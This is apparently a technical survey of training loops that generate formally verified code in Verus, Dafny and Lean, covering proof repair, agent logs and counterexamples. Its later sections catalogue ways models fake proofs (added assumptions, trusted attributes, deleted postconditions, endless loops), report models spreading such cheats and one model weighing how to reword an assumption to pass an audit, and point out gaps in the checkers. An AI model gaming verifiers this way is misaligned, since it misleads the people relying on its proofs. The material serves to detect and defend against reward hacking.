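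This method could not start from the untrained model, which solved 0.4% of Dafny2Verus at the first attempt. At that rate, about 97% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and a group with equal rewards provides no training signal. Yang first raised the score to 26.6% by fine-tuning the model, initially on examples from two larger models and then on its own verified output. PSV's simpler training doesn't need this preparation, because it collects successes from the whole pool before each update.

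Yang reports that ANCORA scored 81.5% on Dafny2Verus without an example in the prompt, compared with 65.6% for PSV's main experiment, which used one. The following table adds ANCORA's results with PSV's prompt format, and PSV's results with 32,000 questions per round. All scores are pass@1 after test-time training.

| System | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSV, main experiment | 65.6% | 36.8% | 19.1% |
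| PSV, 32,000 questions per round | 74.3% | 44.3% | 26.3% |
| ANCORA, PSV's prompt format | 74.3% | 41.2% | 18.7% |
| ANCORA, no example in the prompt | 81.5% | 44.1% | 19.2% |

With the same prompt format, PSV's largest run matches ANCORA on Dafny2Verus and does better on the other two benchmarks, but Yang compares ANCORA only with PSV's main experiment. The two systems were also prepared differently, and ANCORA's results come from a single training run on problems from all three benchmarks together. ANCORA's results show that a trained proposer can work, but not that it works better than asking an untrained one for more problems.

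The evidence within ANCORA is more direct. When Yang trained without the proposer's part, progress stopped by step 300, and at step 499 the score on Dafny2Verus was 14.4 points lower than with both parts. With only the proposer's part, the score fell below its starting level by step 400, as the proposed problems became trivial or unsolvable. Yang ran each version only once, but both effects are large.

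The best target difficulty is still unclear. Yang also tried a reward of 4p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed, so the reward is highest when half of them do. In one comparison, this reward reached about 58% on Dafny2Verus, compared with 62% for the exactly-one-success reward, but it did better in some other runs. Excluding more of the easier problems as starting points for new ones did not help. The new problems' pass rate fell by only 0.02, and the pool gained 75 problems between steps 50 and 100 instead of 516.

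Training a proposer can also make its proposals worse, a risk that PSV avoids. In two of Yang's runs, the proposer gradually began to omit postconditions from its specifications or write function bodies, and by the end fewer than one in ten of its proposals were valid. A different rule for choosing starting problems prevented this, but the proposer's output then became very repetitive.

### Ordering the steps within one proof

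The order of work within a single problem may also matter. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples*, by Yuechun Sun, Jun Yang and Kexin Pei, trains a model to establish basic loop invariants before those that depend on them. One of its examples is a binary search that finds where to insert a number in a sorted list. The invariant that everything to the left of `low` is smaller than the target is useful only once other invariants establish that `low` stays within the list.

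Sun and colleagues find these dependencies by giving Verus different subsets of the invariants from a finished proof. They keep the subsets that hold at the start of the loop and survive every pass. If every such subset that contains invariant A also contains B, then A depends on B. During GRPO training, the model gets a reward for a proof that Verus accepts, plus a smaller structural reward:

share of the reference invariants present × share of dependencies in the right order.

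A repair with four of five invariants and three of four dependencies in order scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 before weighting, so a failed proof can still score above zero if it contains the right pieces.

Adding the structural reward to the reward for Verus's verdict raised the share of 471 repair problems solved in one run of up to ten repair steps from 53.7% to 61.6%. That is 37 more problems, but 30 of them come from one benchmark of programs with obscured variable names. If the seven benchmarks are weighted equally, the gain is only three percentage points. The formula rewards the presence of invariants as well as their order, so the experiment does not show that order alone caused the gain.

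Yang found that partial rewards made ANCORA worse, although those runs were exploratory. Those rewards were based on surface features, such as whether a program had any loop annotations, whereas Sun and colleagues compare the annotations with a proof known to work. This comparison is possible when repairing programs that have finished proofs, but not when a model has just invented the problem.

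## Making training examples from failed proofs and agent logs

Most attempts at a proof fail, especially in the early rounds of expert iteration. GPT-4o probably made more than 400,000 attempts to get the 3,673 proofs in SAFE's seed set. Ordinary expert iteration discards the failures, but many of them contain only a small mistake, such as a missing line or a bound that is off by one. Each failure also comes with an error message, and a model trained only on accepted proofs gets no practice in responding to these.

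*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) credits Baldur (First et al., 2023) with establishing the use of the proof checker's error message to repair failed proofs. SAFE applies this idea to Verus and also uses the failed proofs as training data.

### Pairing failed proofs with working ones

When a model proves a program, Chen and colleagues use its earlier failed proofs of that program to make repair examples. Each example consists of a failed proof, the errors Verus reported for it, and the working proof. Training uses the same loss as for proof completion, but the input is the failed proof and its errors.

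SAFE trains one model to both write and repair proofs, with the prompt specifying which task to do. The final model's training data included 10,486 repair examples and 9,706 verified programs. Programs that the model never proved gave no repair examples, so failed proofs of the hardest programs still go unused. VeruSyn collects the same kind of pair on a much larger scale. About 1.2 million of its 6.9 million programs passed Verus only after a repair, and each has a matching failed version.

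One of SAFE's repairs concerns a function that checks whether an array is sorted. In simplified notation:

```
is_sorted(arr) returns r
    requires    arr is not empty
    ensures     r = (arr is in ascending order)

    index := 0
    while index < length(arr) - 1
        invariant   index < length(arr)
                    arr[0..index-1] is in ascending order   <- failed proof
                    arr[0..index] is in ascending order     <- repaired proof
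        if arr[index] > arr[index+1]  then  return false
        index := index + 1
    return true
```

The two marked lines are alternatives. The invariant in the failed proof is true, but Verus cannot show that each pass preserves it. When `index` is 2, the invariant covers positions 0 and 1. The next pass compares positions 2 and 3 and raises `index` to 3, so the invariant must then cover positions 0 to 2. The previous pass compared positions 1 and 2, but the invariant does not record the result. Verus therefore reports that the invariant is not satisfied at the end of the loop body. It also reports that the postcondition fails, because the invariant leaves out the last element when the loop ends.

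The SAFE model extended the invariant by one position, which removed both errors. Each pass through the loop then adds the comparison it has just made, and at the end the invariant covers the whole array. A model that started from scratch would have had to produce the correct parts of the proof again.

### What repair adds

Chen and colleagues tested proof repair on VerusBench after each round of training. The models first wrote ten proofs per task. If all ten failed, the models wrote ten repairs of each.

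| DeepSeekCoder model | Repair examples in training | Solved with 10 proofs | Solved with 10 proofs and 100 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33B, round 1 | none | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 33B, round 2 | 9,910 | 49.6% | 65.5% |
| 33B, round 3 | 10,486 | 54.0% | 70.5% |

The final model solved 75 of the 139 tasks with ten proofs per task, and repairing failed proofs raised the total to 98. With 100 fresh proofs per task instead, it solved 83 tasks (59.7%), 15 fewer than with repair, which used only slightly more proofs. Each repair takes more compute than a fresh proof, because the prompt includes the failed proof and its errors. The advantage was smaller with only two attempts per task. One proof and one repair solved 49.6% of the tasks, compared with 46.8% for two fresh proofs.

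The round 1 model did not improve with its 100 repairs. It had been trained on GPT-4o's seed set, which included no repair examples. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeekCoder showed the same pattern. Repair did not help it in round 1 but raised its score from 26.7% to 52.5% in round 2. This suggests that a weak model has to learn repair from examples and cannot rely on error messages alone. The evidence is not conclusive, because the later models had also trained on many more finished proofs, and Chen and colleagues did not train a version that left out only the repair examples.

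Experiments in Lean also show how badly repair can work without such training. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) tested two models on difficult competition maths problems, with four attempts per problem, and changed only the prompt. Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, solved 45 of 167 problems when prompted only to write a correct proof. It solved 18 when the prompt also included its failed proof, and 40 when the prompt included the failed proof and the error message. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialist proof model, solved 34 of 137 problems with fresh attempts and 12 when given the failed proof and its error.

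The main problem seems to be that models copy the failed proof. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced its failed proof in 61% of the samples where it saw that proof without the error message. When Li and Li replaced the proof with a failed proof of a different theorem, the model solved 33 problems instead of 14. The error message helped Qwen, mostly by pointing out obsolete Lean syntax, but only enough to offset the harm from showing the failed proof. These results do not contradict SAFE's, since SAFE's model had trained on thousands of examples in which the right answer differs from the failed proof. But they mean any claim about repair needs a comparison with fresh attempts.

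SAFE's model gained less than one percentage point from further rounds of repair. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training pairs are too coarse. A failed proof may contain several mistakes, while the working proof corrects them all at once, so the model cannot tell which edit fixes which error. The working proof may also come from a separate attempt and differ in ways unrelated to the errors. AlphaVerus's error trajectories avoid this last problem because each follows an actual sequence of repairs. Chen and colleagues also found that writing several proofs and repairing each once worked better than writing one proof and repairing it several times.

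### Turning an agent's work into text

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read files, edit them and run programs. Its log records a repair as a series of smaller steps. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Di and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 proof tasks through GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. They saved its reasoning, its actions and every version of the program it sent to Verus, but kept a log only if the agent finished the proof.

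In one log, Sonnet had to prove a lemma about page tables, which an operating system uses to find data in memory. Sonnet read the 496-line file and ran Verus, which reported 35 successes and one error. Sonnet worked out that the lemma needed a proof by cases, added 85 lines and ran Verus again. Verus rejected an expression that its bit-vector mode does not support. After more edits, the last of which removed an unnecessary assertion, Verus reported 36 successes and no errors.

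Di and colleagues make two kinds of training example from such a log. If P₀ is the original program, P₁ to Pₙ are the later versions, and Sₖ is the reasoning and actions between one version and the next, the examples have these forms:

- complete log: P₀ → S₁, P₁, S₂, P₂, …, Sₙ, Pₙ
- single step: Pₖ₋₁ → Sₖ, Pₖ

In each case, the model learns to write everything to the right of the arrow. A single step resembles a SAFE repair example, but it also includes the reasoning behind the edit, and the result may still contain errors that later steps fix. These steps are close to the finer-grained data that Chen and colleagues suggested.

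The logs come from two sets of tasks. One is a random sample of 2,000 programs that VeruSyn generated, with their proofs removed. The other is all 289 tasks from three of the verified systems in VeruSAGE-Bench: NRKernel (page tables), Storage (storage systems) and Vest (a parser and serializer for binary data). The agent tried each generated program once and each systems task three times.

| Source | Agent runs | Complete logs | Single steps | Total examples |
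|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated programs | 2,000 | 871 | 2,300 | 3,171 |
| Systems tasks | 867 | 524 | 862 | 1,386 |
| Both | 2,867 | 1,395 | 3,162 | 4,557 |

Di and colleagues kept each log when the agent proved a systems task more than once, because the reasoning often differed. They excluded all 289 tasks from their later tests, leaving 560 tasks from the other systems.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B first on the 6.9 million generated programs, then on the 4,557 log examples. The first stage took about 48 hours and the second about two hours, both on the same 32 GPUs. The log examples needed a context window of 32,768 tokens, four times the length used for the generated programs.

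### A stronger teacher

The choice of agent made a large difference. Di and colleagues repeated the process with o4-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, in place of Sonnet. The table gives results on the 560 remaining systems tasks. The last column shows results with 100 first attempts and up to 500 repairs per task.

| Training data | 100 attempts | With repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generated programs only | 15% | 20% |
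| Generated programs and o4-mini's logs | 15% | 22% |
| Generated programs and Sonnet 4.5's logs | 39% | 49% |

The o4-mini logs added almost nothing. Their reasoning may have been worse, but there were probably also fewer of them, since o4-mini finishes far fewer proofs and only successful runs count. Di and colleagues do not report how many logs it produced, so the test does not show whether the cause was worse reasoning or fewer logs.

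A model fine-tuned on Sonnet's logs learns from a stronger model rather than improving itself. Verus is used to select the logs, but Sonnet produces the reasoning and the proofs. In SAFE's later rounds, by contrast, DeepSeekCoder trained on proofs it had found itself. A team that wants to replicate the VeruSyn result therefore needs access to a model that can already prove systems code. The experiment provides no evidence that the smaller model could have achieved that result without a stronger one.

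The trained Qwen model had no tools during the tests. It received a task or a failed proof and wrote its answer as text, so the logs served mainly as examples of how to reason about a proof. Training on the logs made the model worse at small programs. The share of VerusBench it solved at the first attempt fell from 57% to 18%, though with 100 attempts the share fell only from 79% to 75%. Di and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between the logs and the short programs in the benchmark.

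### Several examples from one program

Agent logs are one way to get more than one training example from a program. ATLAS, the system that turns programming-contest problems into verified Dafny, saves all the intermediate attempts, the feedback on them and the final program. Bakšys and colleagues used this record to make examples of six tasks:

| Task | Examples |
|---|---|
| Write a program from an English description | 2,751 |
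| Write a specification from an English description | 5,225 |
| Write code from a specification | 2,751 |
| Repair a specification | 2,353 |
| Repair an implementation | 4,562 |
| Restore proof annotations that had been removed | 1,743 |
| Total | 19,385 |

The 2,751 programs gave about seven examples each, and 36% of the examples are repairs. The last task has fewer examples than there are programs because Dafny can verify about 1,000 of the programs without any annotations, which leaves nothing to restore.

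Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B on these examples raised its five-attempt score on DafnySynthesis from 15.8% to 65.8%, about twice the gain of 24.5 percentage points on DafnyBench. DafnySynthesis has 178 test problems made from MBPP. For each one, the model has to write the whole program, including its specification, from an English description, a function signature and three test cases. The larger gain makes sense because much of the training data teaches the model to write specifications and code, which DafnyBench already supplies.

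Additional attempts on DafnyBench helped the trained model very little. It solved 55.8% at the first attempt and 56.9% within ten, while Claude 3 Opus, an older commercial model, went from 53.8% to 67.8%. Bakšys and colleagues suggest that their model's small size may be the reason. Another possible cause is that seven examples from the same program add less variety than examples from seven programs. The researchers did not test a version trained without the repair examples or with only one example per program, so it is unclear how much the expansion contributed.

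In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) made an even larger set, with 31,000 examples, from attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on existing Dafny benchmarks. They paired every failed attempt with the annotations that came with the benchmark program. Unlike SAFE, which needs a model to find a working proof first, this method can use failures on programs that no model has solved. But it requires finished proofs from the start, which a new verification language lacks. The number of examples is also a poor measure of variety, because many of them must share a program. Banerjee and colleagues set aside 197 DafnyBench programs for testing, which left at most 585 to learn from.

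Some models were also trained on plain-language rewrites of Dafny's error messages, to teach them what the messages mean. Training a 14-billion-parameter model with these explanations slightly lowered its success rate on the first attempt but raised it after five, as would be expected if the explanations mainly teach repair. The best result came from making the first three attempts using a model trained without explanations and the last two using a model trained with them.

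DafnyPro's best 7B and 14B systems proved 68% and 70% of the 197 test programs within five attempts. ATLAS scored 56.9%, but the comparison favours DafnyPro, whose models were trained on other programs from DafnyBench. At test time, DafnyPro also removes faulty invariants automatically and gives the model hints about common proof techniques. ATLAS used neither aid and did not train on DafnyBench.

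### Adding a counterexample

An error message usually identifies the line that failed but not the reason. A counterexample can show the reason by giving specific values that make the claim false. Z3 can in principle produce such values, but they are hard to use. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that finds the largest number in an array. Verus generated a 7,083-line query for it, and Z3 returned "unknown" and a 3,130-line log in which the program's variables no longer had their original names.

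ExVerus instead prompts a language model to write a much smaller query about the original variables, for example with an array of only two elements. Z3 solves that query and returns values that a model can read. For errors in loop invariants, ExVerus also inserts the values into a copy of the loop body and uses Verus to check that they break the invariant. A model then uses the counterexample to repair the proof. ExVerus does this at inference time, without training, at an average cost of $0.04 per task.

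TopoVerus, a later system from *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples*, trains its repair model to write the counterexample itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reasoning in the initial training examples, so the smaller model learns from a stronger one, as with VeruSyn's agent logs. The reasoning always gives the values of the variables, then traces what the program does with them and states which claim fails. A repair plan and the complete working proof follow.

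In one case, a function finds the largest profit from buying on one day and selling on a later one. It loops through a list of prices and keeps the best profit so far in `max_pro`. Under the faulty invariant, no pair of days in the whole list gives a profit above `max_pro`. Verus reports only that the invariant is not satisfied before the loop. The trained model gave the prices 5, 3 and 7 as a counterexample. Before the loop starts, `max_pro` is 0, but buying at 5 and selling at 7 gives a profit of 2. The invariant should cover only the days that the loop has already processed.

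Sun and colleagues found that this structure helped even before reinforcement learning. With the same base model, QwQ-32B, it raised the share of the 471 repair problems solved to 50.5%, from 39.3% with ordinary written reasoning. Reinforcement learning with Verus's verdict as the main reward then added 3.2 points, and the structural reward added more. On the 53 systems tasks, however, the counterexample format lowered the number solved from eight to five, and only reinforcement learning raised it above eight. Tan also used reinforcement learning to teach repair in Dafny. The model read the verifier's feedback and tried again during training, so this method requires no stored repair examples.

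Sun and colleagues then tested whether the counterexamples help other models. For each of 118 difficult failures, they gave three models the same failed proof and error message and changed only the diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 46 with the fully trained model's counterexamples and 37 with diagnoses from the model trained on ordinary reasoning. The corresponding figures were 23 and 14 for DeepSeek-V4, and 18 and 16 for Qwen3-Coder. The counterexamples seem to contain useful information, although the numbers are small. Unlike ExVerus, TopoVerus does not check the counterexamples, and the model sometimes describes an execution that could not happen. This can waste a repair attempt, but it cannot make Verus accept a wrong proof.

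## Rejecting proofs that pass without proving anything

Every loop that generates training data relies on the verifier to separate good examples from bad ones, but a program can pass Verus without a proof of the original claim. Verus has features that make it accept a claim without proof. Developers need them because a proof about a storage system has to take some facts about the hardware as given, and because assuming the missing parts of an unfinished proof makes it easier to debug. A model can use the same features to skip a proof it cannot write. The Verus guide warns that language models often do this on difficult tasks, and advises developers to use a cheat checker.

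### Four kinds of cheating proof

The simplest cheat is an added assumption. Di and colleagues print an example in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up*, where a function checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold t. In simplified notation:

```
below_threshold(v, t) returns result
    ensures     result = (every element of v is below t)

    for i from 0 to length(v) - 1
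        if v[i] ≥ t  then  return false
    assume(every element of v is below t)      <- cheat
    return true
```

The code is correct, but proving it requires a loop invariant stating that all elements before position i are below t. The `assume` line instead supplies the conclusion without proof. A model trained on this example would learn to write an assumption where it should write an invariant.

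The second cheat is a function marked as trusted. The attribute `external_body` makes Verus accept a function's postcondition without checking its body. *TLA-Verus* (2026), which describes agents that prove how systems behave over time, gives an extreme case:

```
[external_body]
lemma any_fact()
    ensures     false
```

Any function that calls this lemma can prove any claim. Z3 looks for a case where the known facts hold but the claim does not, and no such case exists once the facts include "false". The statement `assume(false)` has the same effect in one line.

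A model can also change the specification. Di and colleagues found this to be the most common kind of cheating, and one of their examples is a lemma about the size of a set:

```
nat_set_size(s, bound)
    requires    s contains exactly the numbers from 0 to bound - 1
    ensures     s is finite                   <- the cheat deletes "ensures"
                s has exactly bound elements
```

Without the word `ensures`, the last two lines become preconditions, so the lemma assumes everything it was supposed to prove and has no postconditions. In a larger project, Verus would probably report errors wherever other code relied on the lemma, but a stand-alone training task may contain no such code.

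The fourth kind is an endless loop before the return:

```
rolling_max(numbers) returns result
    ensures     result has the same length as numbers
                each result[i] is the largest of numbers[0..i]

    (ordinary code without loop invariants)
    loop { assert(true) }                     <- cheat
    return result
```

A postcondition only has to hold when a function returns. This function never returns, so there is nothing to prove, and the compiled program would hang. Verus guaranteed only that any result a function returned would be correct, so accepting such programs was not a logical error.

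Di and colleagues list `assume`, `admit`, `assert(false)`, `external_body` and `axiom` as markers of an unproved assumption, but `assert(false)` does not belong on the list. It requires Verus to prove "false", and Verus reports an error if it cannot. The Verus guide describes assertions as proof obligations, and Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* does not include them among the ways to introduce an assumption. `assert(false)` succeeds only where the known facts contradict each other or the program can never reach it. Legitimate proofs use it to close an impossible case, so a checker that bans it will discard some good examples.

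### How one cheat takes over a loop

Aggarwal and colleagues ran AlphaVerus on 100 DafnyBench programs without any of its filters. At first, only one translation contained `assume(false)`. Verus accepted it, so it entered the pool of prompt examples, and the model soon used the same line in all its programs. Verus then accepted a large number of translations, but the number of correct ones levelled off. When the team blocked `assume(false)`, the model used other tricks, such as trivial specifications and a rarely used option that allows infinite loops. The experiment removed all the filters together, so it does not measure how much each one contributes.

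A simple calculation explains why the takeover is so fast. Suppose that a share q of the model's attempts cheat and that every cheat passes, while an honest attempt passes with probability p. The share of cheats among the accepted programs is then

q / (q + (1 − q) × p).

If 1% of attempts cheat, every cheat passes, and 1% of honest attempts pass, about half of the accepted programs are cheats. If the model then copies its examples, so that half of the next round's attempts cheat, about 99% of that round's accepted programs will be cheats. Under these assumptions, each round multiplies the ratio of cheats to honest attempts by 1/p, where p is the fraction of honest attempts that pass. Here that factor is 100. Cheating therefore spreads fastest when few honest attempts pass, which is usually the case at the start of a bootstrapping loop.

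A team could delete cheats after a single pass, but in a loop they become examples that the model can copy in later rounds. According to the AlphaVerus appendix, each prompt contains a random half of the example pool. If every batch of 32 samples gets its own selection, the 256 attempts at one program use eight prompts, and a single bad example has a 99.6% chance of appearing in at least one. A cheat also prevents the repair of failed translations of the same program in that round, because AlphaVerus repairs them only when no candidate has passed.

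Fine-tuning can produce the same spiral through the model's weights. Di and colleagues warn that a model trained without a cheat filter will cheat more and more. They also observe that smaller models are especially prone to cheating, but give no rates. This would make sense, because a weaker model has a lower p, so cheats would make up a larger share of its accepted programs even if it cheated no more often than a strong model.

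### Searching for forbidden text

AlphaVerus's first defence is a set of handwritten text rules that reject programs containing `assume(false)`, the attribute `#[verifier::external]` or a trivial precondition. These rules take little compute and block the most common trick in the unfiltered run.

They also depend on exact wording. A rule for `assume(false)` misses the assumption in the threshold example, which states the conclusion itself, and would also miss `assume(1 == 2)`. Attributes can have several spellings. *TLA-Verus* prints `#[verifier::external_body]`, while the repair prompts that Yang and colleagues wrote for ExVerus forbid `#[verifier(external_body)]`.

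The next table compares the rules that Aggarwal and colleagues give as examples with VeruSyn's keyword list. AlphaVerus's full list may be longer.

| Construct | What Verus accepts without proof | AlphaVerus's examples | VeruSyn's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assume(false)` | Everything that follows | yes | yes |
| `assume` with another claim | That claim | no | yes |
| `admit` | The current claim | no | yes |
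| `external_body` | The function's postcondition | no | yes |
| `axiom` | The lemma | no | yes |
| `external` | Nothing, but Verus ignores the whole item | yes | no |
| `assume_specification` | A specification for a function defined elsewhere | no | no |

If a model marks the function it has to prove as `external`, Verus has nothing to check. According to Verus' *assume_specification* page, Verus accepts a specification given with the `assume_specification` directive without proof, much as it does with `external_body`. A text search for "assume" would find this directive, but a search for `assume` statements would not.

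### Comparing the specification before and after

Text rules cannot detect a deleted `ensures`, because the cheat adds no suspicious word. VeruSyn instead compares the program the model received with the program it returned. A parser turns each program into a syntax tree, in which a condition such as `s.len() == bound` is a node with the two sides and the comparison sign below it. The checker then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, for every function's specification:

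```
hash(node)
    if node has no children    return md5(text of node)
    h := md5(type of node)
    for each child             h := h | hash(child)
    return h

compatible(before, after)
    for each function f in before
        if after has no function named f              return no
        if the hashes of f's specifications differ    return no
    return yes
```

The md5 function is a standard way to turn text into a fingerprint. Because the check works on the tree, line breaks and indentation do not matter. The check covers only functions that were already there, so the model may add helper lemmas. In the set example, moving two conditions from `ensures` to `requires` changes the tree, so the checker rejects the proof.

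The printed algorithm does not specify what the bar in `h | hash(child)` means. If it concatenates the fingerprints, the order of the children affects the result. If it means bitwise "or", as in many programming languages, then `a < b` and `b < a` get the same fingerprint, and a model could reverse a comparison without being detected. Anyone who copies the method should use an operation that depends on order.

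A larger gap is that the algorithm can miss changes to definitions. A function in IronKV, a verified key-value store, removes an element from a sorted list without duplicates. Its precondition and postcondition both require the list to be `valid`, which is defined separately. If a model leaves the function's specification unchanged but redefines `valid` as "false", no list satisfies the precondition, and Verus accepts the function without a proof. The printed algorithm misses this change unless the implementation treats the body of a definition as part of its specification. A safe comparison has to include every definition that the specification uses, directly or through other definitions.

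The algorithm also ignores the executable code. In proof completion, the model is supposed to leave that code unchanged, so a checker could strip the proof annotations from the original and the model's output and compare what remains. This would also catch the endless loop, which is executable code. The comparison isn't possible in verified code generation because there is no original code.

### Counting added assumptions

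Banning all assumptions would make systems code unusable as training material, because real projects contain legitimate ones. VeruSyn therefore looks for assumption keywords in the program before and after the model's changes, and rejects the output if the model has added any. *TLA-Verus* uses the same principle and ignores comments. It also catches an `assume(false)` hidden inside a macro. A checker that only looks for `assume` statements in the syntax tree could miss this, because many parsers don't analyse the code inside macros.

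Counting assumptions misses replacements. If the original contains one harmless assumption and the model changes it to `assume(false)`, the count stays at one. Comparing the text of each assumption detects the change.

Self-synthesis creates another problem, because the model writes the original program as well as the proved version. An assumption already in the original would look legitimate because the model didn't add it while writing the proof. For programs the model wrote, a team should reject every assumption that a person hasn't approved. The Verus guide also mentions a `--no-cheating` mode that flags `assume` statements, which is a useful second check.

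### Requiring loops to end

VeruSyn relies on Verus itself to block the endless loop. Verus now requires a `decreases` clause on loops, and the cheat in `rolling_max` fails because no expression shrinks on each pass of a loop that does nothing.

The Verus guide's syntax page states the same requirement for recursive functions. Without it, a lemma with the postcondition "false" could call itself and use its own postcondition as the proof.

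The list of forbidden additions should include the attribute that turns off the loop check. Trusted functions might also bypass the check, because the check assumes that the functions a loop calls will terminate.

### Testing whether the proof depends on the claim

Keyword lists can only catch tricks that somebody has thought of. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test for Lean that replaces the statement to be proved with a meaningless one about which nothing is known, then runs the old proof again. If the proof still works, it did not depend on the original statement, most likely because its assumptions contradict each other.

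The team added the test after a formal statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals (functions used in optics) passed a check of its meaning even though two of its assumptions contradicted each other. Because of the contradiction, the same proof would have worked for any conclusion.

A similar test should work in Verus. A checker could replace the postcondition with an undefined property and see whether Verus still accepts the function. This would catch `assume(false)`, a lemma whose postcondition is `false`, an endless loop and the altered definition of `valid`. It would not catch the cheat in `below_threshold`, because assuming the original conclusion does not help prove the undefined property. The checker would therefore still need to search for assumptions. The test can also expose preconditions that contradicted each other from the start, which are a fault in the specification, not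 the proof.

### Audits during reinforcement learning

The checks matter more in reinforcement learning, because it directly rewards whatever passes. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues train models to write verified programs in Dafny and, using the Nagini verifier, in Python. They audit every submission by comparing its parsed specification with the original and searching for added assumptions, axioms and instructions to skip verification.

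The reward makes cheating worse than failing:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, unchanged specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, but with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Added assumption or skipped check | −2 or less |

At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. Ma and colleagues attribute this to models rewriting specifications they had been told not to change. Some of these changes may have been copying mistakes rather than shortcuts, but they spoil training data either way. The failure rate on DafnyBench fell for every model, and was close to zero for the largest, a 35-billion-parameter model, by the end of training. On the Nagini code generation tasks, the rate ended at 0.4%.

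These figures only count cheating that the audit can detect. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the second part of their audit is only as strong as its list of cheats for each language. Training rewards undetected cheating as well as honest proofs, so a low failure rate cannot rule out cheats missing from the list. In one logged episode, the model found that no program could satisfy the specification and added an assumption that made Dafny accept everything. The audit penalised this, and on its next turn the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check.

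The team penalises the submitted program, not this kind of reasoning, because earlier research found that penalising a model for revealing its cheating teaches it to hide the evidence.

Their audit may have the same gap with definitions. According to the appendix, it compares preconditions, postconditions, termination measures and type declarations, but not the bodies of functions that postconditions mention. The appendix also lists function bodies among those the code generation task removes, although the main text mentions only methods, constructors and lemmas. If models had to write functions that appear in postconditions, they could choose definitions that made those postconditions trivial. This possibility is worth ruling out before accepting the reported 100% on the Nagini tasks.

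Some cheats are in the code being verified. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) describes an audit for Rocq, a proof assistant, that requires an unchanged specification and no unproved lemmas or axioms. The audit also checks for five patterns of empty solution. In one, the condition that decides whether the system may write data is always false, so a theorem about every permitted write is true only because no writes are permitted. Searching for assumptions would not catch this. However, the patterns are specific to one kind of system, and a team would have to write new ones for each type of task.

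*ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system of agents that write Rocq proofs about scheduling, uses a separate process to audit each finished proof, so an agent that has altered the state of its own Rocq session cannot influence the final check. Because the audit checks the proof again, the tools that the agent uses while searching for it do not have to be trustworthy. The audit may reject some valid proofs, which is a reasonable tradeoff for clean training data.

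In any language, a keyword search for cheats can flag harmless text. The Lean audit in *Sage* (2026) removes comments and quoted text before it counts `sorry` and `admit`, which stand in for missing proofs. Otherwise, a comment such as "no sorry needed here" would count as a cheat.

### Flaws in the verifier

All these checks depend on Verus and its solver being correct. A bug that made Verus accept a false claim would be hard to notice, and a self-improving loop could spread programs that exploit the bug, just as it spreads `assume(false)`.

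Rechecking old data with a newer version of the verifier offers some protection. Yang and colleagues found that four of the 150 VerusBench tasks no longer verify with more recent tools. When they reran AutoVerus with GPT-4o, it solved 75.3% of the benchmark with the August 2024 version of Verus and 52.7% with the July 2025 version. They attribute the drop to AutoVerus's prompts, which were written for the older error messages, and to the newer Verus rejecting some proofs that the older one accepted. A verifier can become stricter about how a proof is written without having had a bug, so these rejections don't show that the old proofs were wrong. But a proof that fails after an update is worth checking before it goes back into the training set.

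### A checklist for a new language

A team that builds a data-making loop for another verification language can apply the same defences before the first round:

1. Read the manual and list every feature that makes the verifier accept a claim, skip a function or stop checking termination. Include alternative spellings and macros.
2. Test the list by writing one cheating program for each feature, and confirm that the checker rejects all of them.
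3. Compare the parsed specification before and after, together with every definition it depends on. For proof completion, compare the executable code as well.
4. Reject any assumption that was not in the original task. If the model also wrote the task, reject all of them.
5. Require loops and recursive functions to terminate, and forbid the option that turns this off.
6. Replace the postcondition with a meaningless one, and reject the program if it still verifies.
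7. Run the final check in a fresh process, with a fixed version of the verifier that the model cannot alter.
8. Read a sample of accepted programs before each new round, especially after a sudden rise in the success rate.

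## Rejecting specifications that demand too little

A proof can be honest and still be nearly useless for training, because the specification may ask for almost nothing. Chen and colleagues print such a case from SAFE's data, a function for the greatest common divisor of two unsigned numbers. In simplified notation:

```
gcd(a, b) returns result
    requires    a > 0
                b ≥ 0
    ensures     result > 0

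    while b ≠ 0
        invariant   a > 0
                    b ≥ 0
        temp := b
        b := a mod b
        a := temp
    return a
```

The code correctly implements Euclid's algorithm. But the postcondition only requires a positive result, so a function that always returns 1 would also satisfy it. The proof copies the two preconditions into the loop, and a model can learn little from that.

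Verus cannot detect the problem because it takes the specification as given. The checks for cheating proofs do not detect it either, because this proof adds no assumption and leaves the specification unchanged.

In proof completion, weak specifications fill the training set with trivial proofs. In verified code generation, the model may also learn to write trivial programs, such as one that returns 1. Because weak specifications are easier to satisfy, they are more common among accepted programs than among generated ones.

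### Scoring a specification with test cases

SAFE filters specifications before any model tries to prove them. A perfect specification would be correct, meaning that every right implementation satisfies it, and complete, meaning that every wrong implementation violates it. Nobody can check all possible implementations, so SAFE estimates both properties from test cases. It also makes altered test cases by replacing the correct output with a random different value. It then calculates two scores:

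- correctness = the share of correct test cases that the specification admits
- completeness = the share of altered test cases that the specification rejects

SAFE keeps a specification if its correctness is at least 80% and its completeness at least 60%.

Verus can calculate both scores without running the function. SAFE replaces the function's body with `assume` statements that fix the inputs and the output, then has Verus try to prove the postcondition. If Verus succeeds, the specification admits that test case. The assumptions are acceptable because SAFE uses the result only for scoring, not for training.

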